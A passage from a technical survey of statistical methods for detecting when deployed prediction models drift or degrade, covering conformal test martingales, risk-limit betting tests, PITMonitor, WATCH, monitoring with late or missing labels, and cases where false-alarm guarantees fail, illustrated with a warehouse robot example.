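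Freezing the comparison set to prevent fading can cause false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that p-values computed from the same fixed set depend on one another. Suppose a frozen set of 100 grasps contains only five failures, although the true failure rate is 10%. (About 6% of such sets would contain five or fewer.) Every later failure then looks rarer than it is. A bettor who exploits this gains about 0.02 nats per grasp and typically reaches 20 units after 150 grasps, although nothing has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) accordingly describes its fixed-set runs as illustrative and does not claim the usual false-alarm bound for them. The operator can safely freeze the rule that computes the scores, as Volkhonskiy and colleagues do, provided that the comparison set keeps growing.

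### Deciding when to retrain

Vovk and colleagues use conformal test martingales to decide when to retrain a prediction model. In their main example, a model learns to predict the quality ratings of white wines from their chemistry and then has to rate red ones. They split 3,299 white wines into three parts. Each part in turn starts the comparison set while the model trains on the other two, which gives three martingales. With a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), wealth reached about 10⁷⁰ on red wines and shrank on further white ones. In one run that used the size of the error as its score, growth stopped about 900 red wines after the change because red wines no longer counted as unusual. The researchers call this "decay".

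They also compared a single martingale with the conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, using thresholds of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 respectively. The data changed after 1,000 white wines. With a neural network and signed errors, the median detection delays over 1,000 simulations were 55, 55 and 51 wines. The single martingale's lower threshold gave it no advantage because it had already lost most of its wealth before the change. Its wealth typically falls tenfold every 580 observations on stable data, so it would have had about 0.02 units left and needed to grow 5,000-fold to reach 100.

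The choice of score made a larger difference. For a support vector model, the single martingale had a median delay of 156 wines with signed errors and 720 with absolute errors, and at least a quarter of the runs with absolute errors never raised an alarm. The fastest score, with a median delay of 29 wines, ignored the quality ratings and measured only the distance to the nearest wine in the training data. However, this score can raise an alarm when the inputs are unfamiliar but the model handles them well and doesn't need retraining.

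#### Two retraining schedules

Vovk and colleagues propose two schedules, both of which retrain the model when two of the three martingales reach 100. On stable data, the probability of this is at most 1.5%. They add a second rule for later changes:

- The variable schedule also retrains when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts totals reach the model's intended lifespan, measured in observations.
- The fixed schedule sets a retraining date in advance, and retrains earlier if two of the three CUSUM statistics reach a threshold found by simulation. For a lifespan of one million observations, a threshold of 400,000 keeps the total false-alarm probability to 3%.

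The variable schedule makes maintenance hard to plan. In 100,000 simulations of one Shiryaev–Roberts total on stable data, with a target of one million, the average time to an alarm was 1.125 million observations, but a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000. After a real alarm, the operator must also decide which data to retrain on. Vovk and colleagues suggest running the test backwards from the newest data until it detects the change.

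#### Better bets on the p-values

The bets in these experiments come from the Simple Jumper, a method that divides the money among three betting functions of the form 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1, and redistributes 1% of the total equally at each step. These linear bets suit the robot poorly. Just after its success rate drops to 0.8, the bet with ε = −1 gains only 0.001 nats per grasp, while a bet half as steep gains 0.013 and one with a step at 0.1 gains the full 0.044. *Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (2021) likewise found in simulations that existing conformal martingales work well in simple cases but leave much room for improvement.

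Straight-line bets also win only when the average p-value moves. If the robot's force errors grow equally in both directions, the p-values of the signed errors gather near 0 and 1, but their average stays at 0.5. Hallberg Szabadváry adds curved bets, including one that wins when p-values gather near 0 and 1. In 3,000 runs on the wine data, combining straight and curved bets reduced the median delay from 86 to 83 wines at a threshold of 100, from 125 to 112 at 10,000 and from 165 to 141 at one million. All these figures come from one dataset.

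Another version averages five martingales that redistribute their money at different rates. One of them in effect never bets, so the average cannot fall below a fifth of a unit. But that share also cannot grow after a change, so the operator still has to rely on the other four to detect it.

Researchers are also trying other ways to choose the bets. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) learns a betting function from past p-values. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) averages over a family of betting functions and gives two examples in which averaging alone does not speed up detection.

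### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies this approach to a model's full predictive distributions. Its detector, PITMonitor, ranks each PIT among all the PITs so far. The null hypothesis is that the PITs are independent draws from one distribution, which need not be uniform. A direct PIT test would eventually reject a model whose error bars had always been too narrow, but PITMonitor raises no alarm unless their accuracy changes. It can also raise an alarm when a model becomes better calibrated, so the operator has to inspect the PITs to see whether calibration improved or worsened.

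The bets come from a histogram of past p-values. The software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into B bins and gives each a starting count of one. If the next p-value falls in bin b, the payoff is

eₜ = B × (count in bin b) / (total count),

with the counts taken before the new p-value arrives. While nothing changes, the bins fill evenly and the payoffs stay near 1. After a change, some bins fill faster, and p-values that land in them earn more than 1.

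PITMonitor opens a bet at every step, and the bet opened at step t receives a share wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) of the initial unit. These are the weighted starting times that gave restarted bets a lifetime limit. All open bets receive the same payoff, so the software has to store only their total:

Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), with M₀ = 0.

If the first three payoffs are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, the totals are 0.60, 0.69 and 1.16. A threshold of 20 still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

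#### The FriedmanDrift experiment

Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, an artificial prediction task from river, a Python library for learning from data streams. He trained a neural network on 10,000 observations to predict a normal distribution for each outcome. The network was accurate and well calibrated before the drift. He generated 10,000 test streams for each of three kinds of drift: sudden, gradual over 500 observations, and local, which started in part of the input space and expanded in steps. Each stream had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it.

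PITMonitor used α = 0.05 and 100 bins. For comparison, Farran ran river's seven drift detectors with their default settings. The table gives the false alarms before the change and the average delay among streams where the first alarm came after it.

| Detector | False alarms | Delay, sudden | Delay, gradual | Delay, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
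| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

The other four detectors (KSWIN, Page–Hinkley, EDDM and HDDM_W) each raised a false alarm on more than 90% of the streams. PITMonitor and ADWIN detected the change on every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. Under local drift, HDDM_A detected the change on only 52.5% of streams and DDM on 22%, so their delays exclude the many streams where they failed.

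PITMonitor mostly missed the first stages of local drift. The drift expanded about 833 and 1,667 observations after it began, and PITMonitor's average delay was 1,919, so the average alarm came after the last expansion. PITMonitor also estimates when the change happened, by finding the point after which the p-values are least uniform. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.2 observations for sudden drift, 6.8 for gradual drift and 1,839 for local drift. In a separate check with three stages of increasing drift, 9,629 of 10,000 estimates were closer to the start of the strongest stage than to the start of the drift.

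### The price of the lifetime guarantee

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a window of recent data and drops the older part when its average differs too much from the newer part's. It limits the probability of a false alarm within one window, but Farran points out that this limit does not cover the whole stream, because the number of implicit tests keeps growing.

In this experiment ADWIN had fewer false alarms than PITMonitor and shorter delays in all three scenarios, so the lifetime guarantee brought no visible benefit. The guarantee becomes useful after the first 2,500 observations. If ADWIN's false alarms continued at 0.9% per 2,500 observations, the probability of at least one would pass 5% after about 14,000 observations and reach 60% after 250,000. A robot that grasps once a minute would reach those points in about ten days and six months. For PITMonitor that probability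 can never exceed 5%, and it had already reached 3.8% in the experiment. Farran did not run longer streams, so the constant rate for ADWIN is an assumption.

Any lifetime limit delays the detection of late changes, which explains part of PITMonitor's extra delay. Here, a bet that opens at observation 2,501 would have to grow 125-million-fold on its own to trigger an alarm.

Another part comes from the histogram. By the time of the change, its 100 bins hold about 26 counts each. Even if the next 25 p-values all fell into the same bin, that bin's payoff would rise only from about 1 to 1.9. A different betting function might adapt faster under the same guarantee. The detectors may also respond to different signals, since drift detectors such as ADWIN typically monitor error rates or average residuals instead of PITs. The gap of 50 observations under sudden drift therefore doesn't measure how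 much the guarantee slows detection. A cleaner comparison would give the same p-values and bets to two detectors, one with a lifetime limit and one without.

The experiment also does not test late changes, because every change came after 2,500 observations. After 25,000, the newest bet would receive a share 100 times smaller, and the histogram would need about ten times as many new p-values to change shape by the same amount. Farran suggests using fewer bins or occasionally resetting the histogram. Resets would not weaken the false-alarm guarantee if the operator scheduled them in advance or based them only on past p-values. But each new histogram would have to be built from scratch, and the experiment does not show how much resets would reduce the delay.

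## Can the test ignore harmless errors and respond only to costly ones?

A direct bet against the robot's predicted success rate of 0.9 will eventually reject that prediction if the true rate is 0.89, although few operators would stop a robot over one extra failure per hundred grasps. A conformal test can raise an alarm even when the model improves. An operator who wants alarms only for errors that matter can choose a loss function, which scores how bad each outcome is, and test whether the expected loss, called the risk, is above a level she can tolerate.

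### Betting that the risk is too high

Suppose the robot handles cardboard boxes and glass bottles. The operator scores a successful grasp as 0, a dropped box as 0.2 and a broken bottle as 1, and sets a limit of 0.1. Her null hypothesis is that the expected loss of each grasp, given everything before it, is at most 0.1. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test this kind of hypothesis with a bet that multiplies the wealth by

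1 + λ(loss − limit).

The bettor chooses λ, the size of the bet, before each grasp. Under the null hypothesis, the expected loss is at most the limit, so the expected factor is at most 1 for any λ of zero or more. She must also keep λ below 1/limit, which is 10 here, so that the factor stays positive even when the loss is 0, its smallest possible value. The factor is then 1 − λ × limit.

With λ = 2, a success multiplies the wealth by 0.8, a dropped box by 1.2 and a broken bottle by 2.8.

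| Grasp | Outcome | Loss | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | dropped box | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| 3 | success | 0 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| 4 | broken bottle | 1 | 2.8 | 2.15 |
| 5 | success | 0 | 0.8 | 1.72 |
| 6 | broken bottle | 1 | 2.8 | 4.82 |

Ville's inequality needs only that the expected wealth never exceeds 1, so a threshold of 20 again gives the 5% lifetime limit.

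If the robot handles only boxes and drops 20% of them, the model's 0.9 is wrong but the risk is 0.04, so the test will probably never raise an alarm. If it handles only bottles and breaks 20% of them, the risk is 0.2. A bet with λ = 10/9 then multiplies the wealth by 2 after a failure and by 8/9 after a success, just like the earlier bet against 0.9, and the test typically takes 67 grasps to raise an alarm.

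Tolerating small errors makes large ones slower to detect. If the operator raises the limit for bottles to 0.15 and the true failure rate is 0.2, the best bet gains only 0.009 nats per grasp, so detection takes about 330 grasps.

### Comparing deployment with earlier performance

Some operators have no fixed limit and only want the model to do about as well in use as it did in testing. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) compares the risk after deployment with the source risk, the expected loss under the original conditions. The operator chooses how large an increase to tolerate.

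Nobody knows either risk exactly. The monitor computes an upper bound on the source risk from a labelled test sample, and a lower bound on the deployed risk from a confidence sequence that it updates as outcomes arrive. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on deployed risk > upper bound on source risk + tolerance.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. Because no test sample can rule out a rare, enormous loss, the losses must be bounded, which excludes log loss.

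This caution can make the monitor slow. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the upper bound from a sample of 1,000 was about 0.025 above the measured risk. Suppose the robot failed on 100 of 1,000 test grasps and the upper bound was again 0.025 above the measured rate. With a tolerance of 0.05, the monitor would have to show that the failure rate exceeds 0.175. If the true rate were 0.2, even a bettor who knew it would typically need about 1,800 grasps to show this.

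In tests on real images, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave corrupted pictures to classifiers trained on clean ones. For a classifier of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only shifting the digits' position was consistently harmful. Another classifier produced sets of possible labels for everyday images and was tuned to miss the correct label at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

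### Current risk and average risk

When conditions drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor tests the running risk, which is the average expected loss over the whole deployment so far. It can be slow to reflect a recent fault. Suppose the robot fails on 10% of its first 1,000 grasps and 20% of later ones, and the limit is 15%. The running risk does not pass the limit until after another 1,000 grasps. Until then the null hypothesis is true, so a valid 5% test will usually raise no alarm. If the failure rate rose after 10,000 grasps instead, the operator would have to wait for another 10,000.

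Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead, so their null hypothesis becomes false on the first grasp after the fault. They also don't need to assume, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do, that observations are independent. But, like any single bet, the test is slower to detect a late change, and their estimate of the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the number of observations before the change.

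Part of the remedy is to bet only when recent losses look too high. Timans and colleagues set

λ = (m − limit) / [v + (m − limit)²],

where m and v are the mean and variance of past losses. They use λ = 0 when m is below the limit, and never let λ exceed half of 1/limit. The bettor therefore keeps her money while the losses look acceptable. If m covered the whole record, however, it would take about as long as the running risk to pass the limit, so they also use sliding windows of recent losses.

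Timans and colleagues warn that short windows can increase false alarms. Using a window only to choose the next λ does not affect the false-alarm guarantee, but dropping old payoffs from the wealth would weaken it, as restarting a losing bet does.

They ran three main experiments, each with a risk limit of 0.1, a false-alarm limit of 10% and 50 trials:

- An image classifier had to flag photos of house numbers among its usual photos of animals and vehicles. The share of house numbers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps.
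- A classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images had to identify land use in the following five years.
- A model trained on a healthy naval gas turbine made predictions as the turbine's compressor wore out, over about 12,000 readings.

Simply comparing the average observed loss with the loss limit caused false alarms in all three experiments. The betting test stayed within the 10% limit on the probability of a false alarm, and it had the shortest delays of the methods that did so. Each experiment monitored many possible decision thresholds, such as how unusual a photo must look before the system flags it. The 10% limit applied to each threshold separately, so an operator monitoring 20 acceptable thresholds could expect up to two false alarms.

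An alarm from this test is evidence that the risk has exceeded the limit at some point, though it may have fallen since. Reversing the bet, with a factor of 1 + λ(limit − loss), tests the hypothesis that the risk is too high, so large wealth is evidence that the model is safe. If the robot's true failure rate is 0.1, it would take about 275 grasps to show that the rate is below 0.15. As Timans and colleagues point out, that conclusion holds for the future only if conditions stay the same.

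### Tolerating a change in the inputs

The mix of inputs can change while a model handles each kind as well as before. Suppose a robot handles only bottles and boxes, and its grip-force error exceeds 5 newtons on 50% of bottles but only 5% of boxes. When bottles make up 20% of the objects, 14% of all errors exceed 5 newtons. If a new customer raises the share of bottles to 60%, 32% of errors do, and an ordinary conformal test is likely to raise an alarm.

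*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by reweighting the earlier errors to match the new mix. Each past bottle counts three times and each past box counts half. In the reweighted record, 32% of errors exceed 5 newtons, so the new errors look ordinary. For more complicated inputs, the software estimates the weights from the output of a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones.

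The null hypothesis is that the outcomes depend on the inputs as before and that the weights are correct. It sets no limit on the risk. In the robot example, large errors have more than doubled in frequency, but the weighted test raises no alarm. WATCH uses the same weights to adjust the model's prediction intervals, which would widen here. A robot that ignored the intervals could therefore cause more damage without triggering an alarm.

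WATCH also runs an ordinary conformal test on the inputs alone. This second test determines when the reweighting begins, and comparing the two tests helps explain an alarm.

| Test on inputs | Weighted test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | no alarm | a mild change in the inputs |
| alarm | alarm | inputs too unfamiliar for reweighting to work |
| no alarm | alarm | a change in how outcomes depend on inputs |

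If both the inputs and their relation to the outcomes changed, both tests would raise alarms, and the operator could not tell which change caused the harm.

On data from a US survey of medical spending, the model's prediction intervals still met their 90% coverage target after a mild shift in the inputs. The ordinary conformal test raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods on harmful changes in how outcomes depend on inputs. The table gives the average delay, measured in observations, over 200 runs. The lifetime tests had a false-alarm limit of 1%, and the restarted detectors had a target run length of 20,000.

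| Dataset | WATCH, lifetime limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, lifetime limit | WATCH, restarted | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is much faster under a lifetime limit, but on two of the datasets the methods are almost equally fast when both restart their bets. This suggests that the good record before the change caused much of the delay in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. WATCH can respond to any change in the pattern of errors, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test responds only to evidence that the prediction intervals miss the outcome more often.

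The theory behind WATCH requires that new observations do not depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues added this condition only in a 2026 revision, noting that their practical null hypothesis satisfies it. To save computation, their software freezes the comparison set once reweighting begins, which can cause false alarms in ordinary conformal tests.

### Missing and late outcomes

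A monitor can't calculate a loss until the outcome arrives. If outcomes arrive late but in order, the operator can settle the bets in that order, and the wealth goes through the same values later. The false-alarm limit still holds, but an alarm that depends on weekly inspection reports may come a week late.

Sometimes most outcomes never arrive. Suppose a camera judges whether each grasp damaged the object, and a person inspects only one object in 16. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two sources. In its simplest form, their estimate of the risk is

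average loss according to the camera on uninspected objects
+ average true loss on inspected objects
− average loss according to the camera on inspected objects.

Suppose the camera classifies 12% of the uninspected objects and 13% of the inspected ones as damaged, but 20% of the inspected ones are actually damaged. The estimate is then 0.12 + (0.20 − 0.13) = 0.19, where the difference in parentheses corrects for the camera's average error.

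The estimate is right on average regardless of the camera's accuracy, though a camera that missed all damage would contribute nothing. But the method needs some true labels at every step, and the inspected objects must come from the same distribution as the rest. If the inspector chose only objects that looked damaged, the correction would be wrong. An accurate camera makes the estimate less variable, which shortens the delay. Zhang and colleagues also use past data alone to adjust how heavily the estimate relies on the substitute labels.

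In the experiments, each step had one true label and 15 substitute ones. Gradually adding noise to images pushed the running risk over its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 using true labels alone. In a second experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its running risk crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using true labels alone. These gains are modest, and by default the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. More accurate substitute labels led to earlier alarms, which came at step 450 on average with labels from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, and at step 509 with labels from a model with three billion parameters.

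The method tests the running risk because Zhang and colleagues want to detect lasting deterioration. Other methods use no true labels after deployment, but they rely on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration or the substitute labels' error rate. Zhang and colleagues note that assumptions about calibration are hard to check. Such assumptions are particularly awkward for an operator who runs the test because she doubts the model's probabilities.

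### Ignoring the level and testing the slope

The operator can also test only one property of the predictions. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitors models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the predicted total can be badly wrong even though the model still ranks the loans correctly. The lender may then only need to correct the overall level.

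Xu assumes that

log-odds of early repayment = a + b × (log-odds predicted by the model).

The intercept a shifts every loan's log-odds by the same amount. The calibration slope b measures how strongly early repayment follows the model's scores. A correct model has a = 0 and b = 1.

The test removes a by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and using only which loans were repaid. Suppose the model gives one loan four times the odds of another, and exactly one of them is repaid early. With a slope of 1, the probability that it was the higher-scored loan is 4/5, whatever the value of a. With a slope of 0.5, the probability is 2/3. A bet on 0.5 against 1 therefore multiplies the stake by (2/3)/(4/5) = 0.83 if the higher-scored loan is repaid early and by (1/3)/(1/5) = 1.67 if the other one is. Under a slope of 1, the expected multiplier is exactly 1.

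Xu applied this to data from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders. The main model's slope was only 0.76 at first, so he tested whether it remained at least 0.646 and monitored the level separately. From January 2016 to August 2025, he followed two versions of the model, one retrained every year and one kept fixed. The level monitor raised an alarm for both in January 2018, and the slope test raised none.

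A third monitor tested for any change in the slope. It signalled a fall for the fixed model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. Its guaranteed average run length is only 20 months, but in simulations with a constant slope it gave a false alarm in at most about 4% of runs over the same period. These signals are consistent with the slope test, because a slope can change and still stay above 0.646.

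Ignoring the level can slow detection. In simulations where the slope fell to 0.55, a restarted version of the slope test took a median of 45 months to raise an alarm. A CUSUM on the scores took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the level had changed, by the larger of two simulated amounts. The slope test also assumes that loans are independent once the month's level is fixed, which a regional recession could make false. A lender whose income depends on the number of early repayments can't treat errors in the level as harmless, so it needs both monitors.

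### Who chooses the loss and the limit?

Podkopaev and Ramdas let the user choose the loss and the tolerance, and Timans and colleagues let the user choose the loss and the limit. We can use statistics to calculate how long a given limit will take to test, but not to decide how many broken bottles are acceptable. The warehouse owner, the bottle's owner and the person who cleans up the glass may disagree about that number.

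People can test different limits on the same record. If they all use the same λ, a stricter limit always produces more wealth, so the probability that any of them ever gets a false alarm is still at most 5%. Each λ has to be small enough for the most lenient limit. The 5% bound does not cover choosing among several loss functions after seeing the results.

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of objects are glass, and the robot's failure rate rises from 10% to 50% on glass but stays at 10% on everything else. The overall rate rises only to 12%, which is within a limit of 15%. A separate test for glass, with a threshold of 40 to allow for running two tests, could raise an alarm after about 11 glass objects, or about 220 grasps in total.

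If the loss omits a harm, the risk test may never detect it. Suppose the operator counts only dropped objects, and a software update makes the robot grip harder, so it drops less fruit but bruises more. The measured risk falls, and the test correctly finds no evidence of a violation. If the model also predicts the pressure on the robot's fingertips, testing those predictions directly could reveal the change, but it would also raise alarms for harmless changes in pressure.

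## When does the false-alarm guarantee fail?

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only if the null hypothesis is true of the stream the monitor reads. A direct bet against the robot's predicted success rate of 0.9 assumes that each grasp succeeds with probability 0.9, given everything before it. A conformal test assumes that the errors are equally likely to come in any order. If the stream violates the test's assumption for a reason the operator doesn't care about, the wealth can pass any threshold even though the robot is working well.

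### A conformal monitor on five real streams

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how often this happens in one system. Three forecasting models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) each predicted the next 96 values of a series. The models' parameters stayed fixed, but a small adapter used recent errors to correct their forecasts. The adapter was a Kalman filter, which tracks its own uncertainty and makes larger corrections when that uncertainty is high. The software ran a conformal test martingale on the adapter's errors, each scaled by the size the adapter expected. When the martingale's wealth reached 20, the software treated this as drift and made the adapter learn faster.

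The data were two series of transformer temperatures and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic, and each test had between 12,922 and 52,117 steps. Three versions of the monitor, three models, five series and three random seeds gave 135 runs on uncorrupted data. If the errors had been exchangeable, a 5% limit would have allowed about 7 of these runs to raise an alarm, on average, but all 135 did. The median first alarm came at step 460, and each run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. The runs aren't independent, because they reuse the same five series, but the expected count of 7 doesn't depend on independence.

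The same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent synthetic scores. Han and Qu also replayed the p-values through CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors, but both still raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000. At a threshold of 10,000, Shiryaev–Roberts raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with the one to five expected from dividing each run's length by the threshold.

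### How the response enlarged the error

Before Han and Qu added the monitor, the adapter had one known weakness, a short burst of very large errors near step 18,536 of the weather series. They wanted the monitor to protect it from such events. Each alarm multiplied the adapter's uncertainty by four and raised its allowance for further change tenfold, with the extra allowance fading over 50 steps. This makes sense after a real change, when the adapter has to learn quickly. During the burst, however, a new alarm came every five to ten steps, so the extra allowance never fully faded and the adapter kept making large corrections in response to the burst's errors.

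With TimesFM 2.5, the squared error at the worst step rose from about 9,800 without the monitor to 115,500 with it. The average over the whole series rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, the errors grew so large that the software ended all six runs. The adapter had never failed this way in 45 runs without the monitor.

When Han and Qu tested the parts of the response separately, multiplying the uncertainty reproduced all six failures, while the tenfold allowance caused none. The failures also depended on an unrealistic feature of the experiment, which revealed all 96 true values as soon as the adapter made its forecast. With a 96-step delay, no run failed, but the monitored adapter still had larger errors than the unmonitored one. It also recovered more slowly from sudden changes in synthetic data, although the response was designed to handle such changes.

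The part of the system that clipped or ignored single extreme errors did help, and it did not need a martingale. After Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the true values in one temperature series with isolated spikes, the unprotected adapter's error rose by 332%, compared with 5% for an adapter with a fixed cutoff. But the cutoff has no false-alarm guarantee, and in a later analysis it treated about a third of clean steps as spikes, although its setting implied a rate of 0.1%.

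### Overlapping targets and an unsettled noise estimate

Han and Qu's monitor compared each score with the last 250 scores and reset its wealth after each alarm, so it was not a textbook conformal test. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed the textbook version on 180 clean runs, and its wealth passed 20 in every one. Even with a false-alarm limit of one in a hundred million, 80 of 90 runs had an alarm. In controlled experiments, they identified two causes.

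The first cause of failure is overlap between forecasts. A forecast made at hour 100 covers hours 101 to 196, and the next covers hours 102 to 197, so they share 95 of their 96 target values. One unusual hour therefore raises the score of 96 forecasts in a row. If the robot predicted after every grasp how many of its next ten grasps would succeed, each dropped object would likewise count against ten predictions.

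To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues scored forecasts that used the true noise level and involved no learning. When each forecast had fresh noise in its targets, 2 or 3 of 60 runs crossed the threshold, depending on how the software broke ties. When consecutive forecasts shared their targets, 58 or 59 did. The forecaster was equally good in both cases, and nothing changed during the runs. But sharing targets gave neighbouring scores a correlation of 95/96, so high scores came in long stretches, which the test flagged as drift.

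The second cause is a noise estimate that hasn't settled. The adapter divides each squared error by this estimate, which it learns as it runs. In synthetic data without drift, the estimate started too high and fell towards the true value, so the average score rose from about 90 to 96. That small rise made new scores outrank most earlier ones. All 11 versions that learned the noise level after a short warm-up raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs, while the eight that held it fixed did so in 1 to 3 of 60. The fixed value was about three times the true one, but dividing every error by the same wrong value doesn't change the ranks of the scores.

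### Partial remedies

Lengthening the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps removes the second problem in the synthetic data, where none of the 60 runs then raised an alarm. On the real series, however, all 45 runs still raised alarms when the noise estimate was held fixed.

The operator can avoid the overlap by using only every 96th score. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee when the scorer uses the true model of the data and the noise is independent. Their proof does not cover a learning adapter, whose current state depends on all the earlier data. On the real series, the share of replays that crossed the threshold fell from about 65% with consecutive scores to about 4% with the same number of scores spaced 96 steps apart. On the weather series, it was still 13% to 19% with spaced scores. Using so few scores also slows detection, and the median delay after an artificial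 shift in the data ranged from 640 to 8,437 steps across the versions tested.

She can also run a test on each of the 96 possible sets of spaced scores and raise an alarm when any test reaches 96 × 20 = 1,920. This uses all the data, but the false-alarm guarantee still requires the scores within each set to be exchangeable, and on the real series they often aren't. When Han and colleagues ran this test on the frozen models' errors, without any adapter, it raised an alarm in 41 of 45 clean runs.

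Another solution is to test a hypothesis that allows for the overlap. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, test whether each PIT is uniform given only the PITs from at least h steps earlier, where h is the forecast horizon, so PITs less than h steps apart may depend on one another. Their test uses the interleaved series of Arnold and colleagues, with a correction that raises a threshold from 20 to 135 for 12-month forecasts and would raise it to 248 for 96-step forecasts.

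The method requires full predictive distributions, and it will reject a model that has always been miscalibrated, even though a conformal test would not. Grob and colleagues were looking for such models, and found that one family of inflation models was systematically overconfident. Its worst failures came during the 2008 financial crisis for US inflation, and when prices surged after the pandemic for the euro area.

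### How adaptation hides a change from its own monitor

An adapter can also cause missed alarms. Han and colleagues shifted the true values by a fixed amount from 60% of the way through each test until the end. The adapter adjusted to the shift within 96 steps, so a monitor that received every 96th score got at most one high value. Within 960 steps, an e-detector applied to the adapter's errors raised no alarms in any of the 45 runs. The same detector applied to the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a shift. The frozen model's scores were still 14 to 17 times their earlier average 2,000 steps after the shift.

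The test would also miss a worn gripper on a robot that relearns its success rate. Once the robot's prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.8, its forecasts are right again and its prediction errors look normal, but the gripper still drops twice as many objects as it did before the wear. To detect this, the operator can also monitor the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the original model.

No guarantee covers a detector that monitors the frozen model, because the model's errors depend on one another. In a live test over the rest of each series, this detector raised false alarms in 8 of 45 runs without a shift. It detected the shift in 43 of 45 runs, with a median delay of 405 steps, or 501 when the true values arrived late.

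The alarm also doesn't indicate how to respond. When the shift was a temporary fault in the recorded values, switching to the frozen model's forecasts cut the error by about a third. When the shift was real and lasting, the same switch doubled the error with delayed feedback and multiplied it by 6.7 with immediate feedback. Pausing the adapter's learning did less harm than switching after a real change, but it raised the error by about 10% to 14% when the recorded values were at fault.

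In this case, it may have been better not to use the adapter. Under realistic feedback, its forecasts were worse than the frozen models' in 29 of 30 comparisons. A different adapter, ORCA, improved on the frozen models for every series except weather, so the result doesn't apply to adapters in general.

### False alarms and correct rejections

None of these results contradicts Ville's inequality. Wherever alarms were common, the scores were not exchangeable.

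| Data | Runs with an alarm | Were the scores exchangeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent synthetic scores | at most 1 of 60 | yes |
| Exact scorer, fresh targets | 2 or 3 of 60 | yes |
| Exact scorer, overlapping targets | 58 or 59 of 60 | no, neighbouring scores shared data |
| Learning adapter, synthetic data without drift | 60 of 60 | no, the noise estimate was still settling |
| Five real series | 135 of 135 | no, for several reasons |

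When targets overlap, an alarm correctly rejects exchangeability. It is a false alarm only if the operator takes it as evidence that the forecaster has become worse. In that case, she has chosen the wrong null hypothesis, and raising the threshold would only delay the alarm.

The alarms on the real series are harder to classify. The scores for electricity use, for example, followed a weekly cycle, so their order carried information. Han and Qu use "clean" to mean only that they hadn't corrupted the data, not that conditions stayed the same. Some alarms may have marked real changes in the weather or traffic, but the experiment has no record of which ones did.

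### Bets that use the outcome

The other breaches come from how the operator builds or combines her tests. The most serious is a bet that depends on the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose the software waits until after each grasp and then uses whichever of two rival forecasts, 0.8 or 0.95, did better. A failure multiplies the wealth by 2, and a success multiplies it by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. If the model is right, the expected factor is

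0.9 × 0.95/0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.15,

and the wealth typically passes 20 after about 25 grasps.

The same information can also leak in less obvious ways, such as when the software scales each error by a standard deviation computed from the whole record, or trains the rival on a batch that includes the current grasp. Grob and colleagues' condition rules out both, because it requires each factor to have an expected value of at most 1 given what was known when the model made its forecast. For a forecast five steps ahead, that means five steps before the outcome. To look for leaks, the operator can cut the record off at the time of the forecast, rerun the software and check that it produces the same bet.

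### Sliding windows and resets

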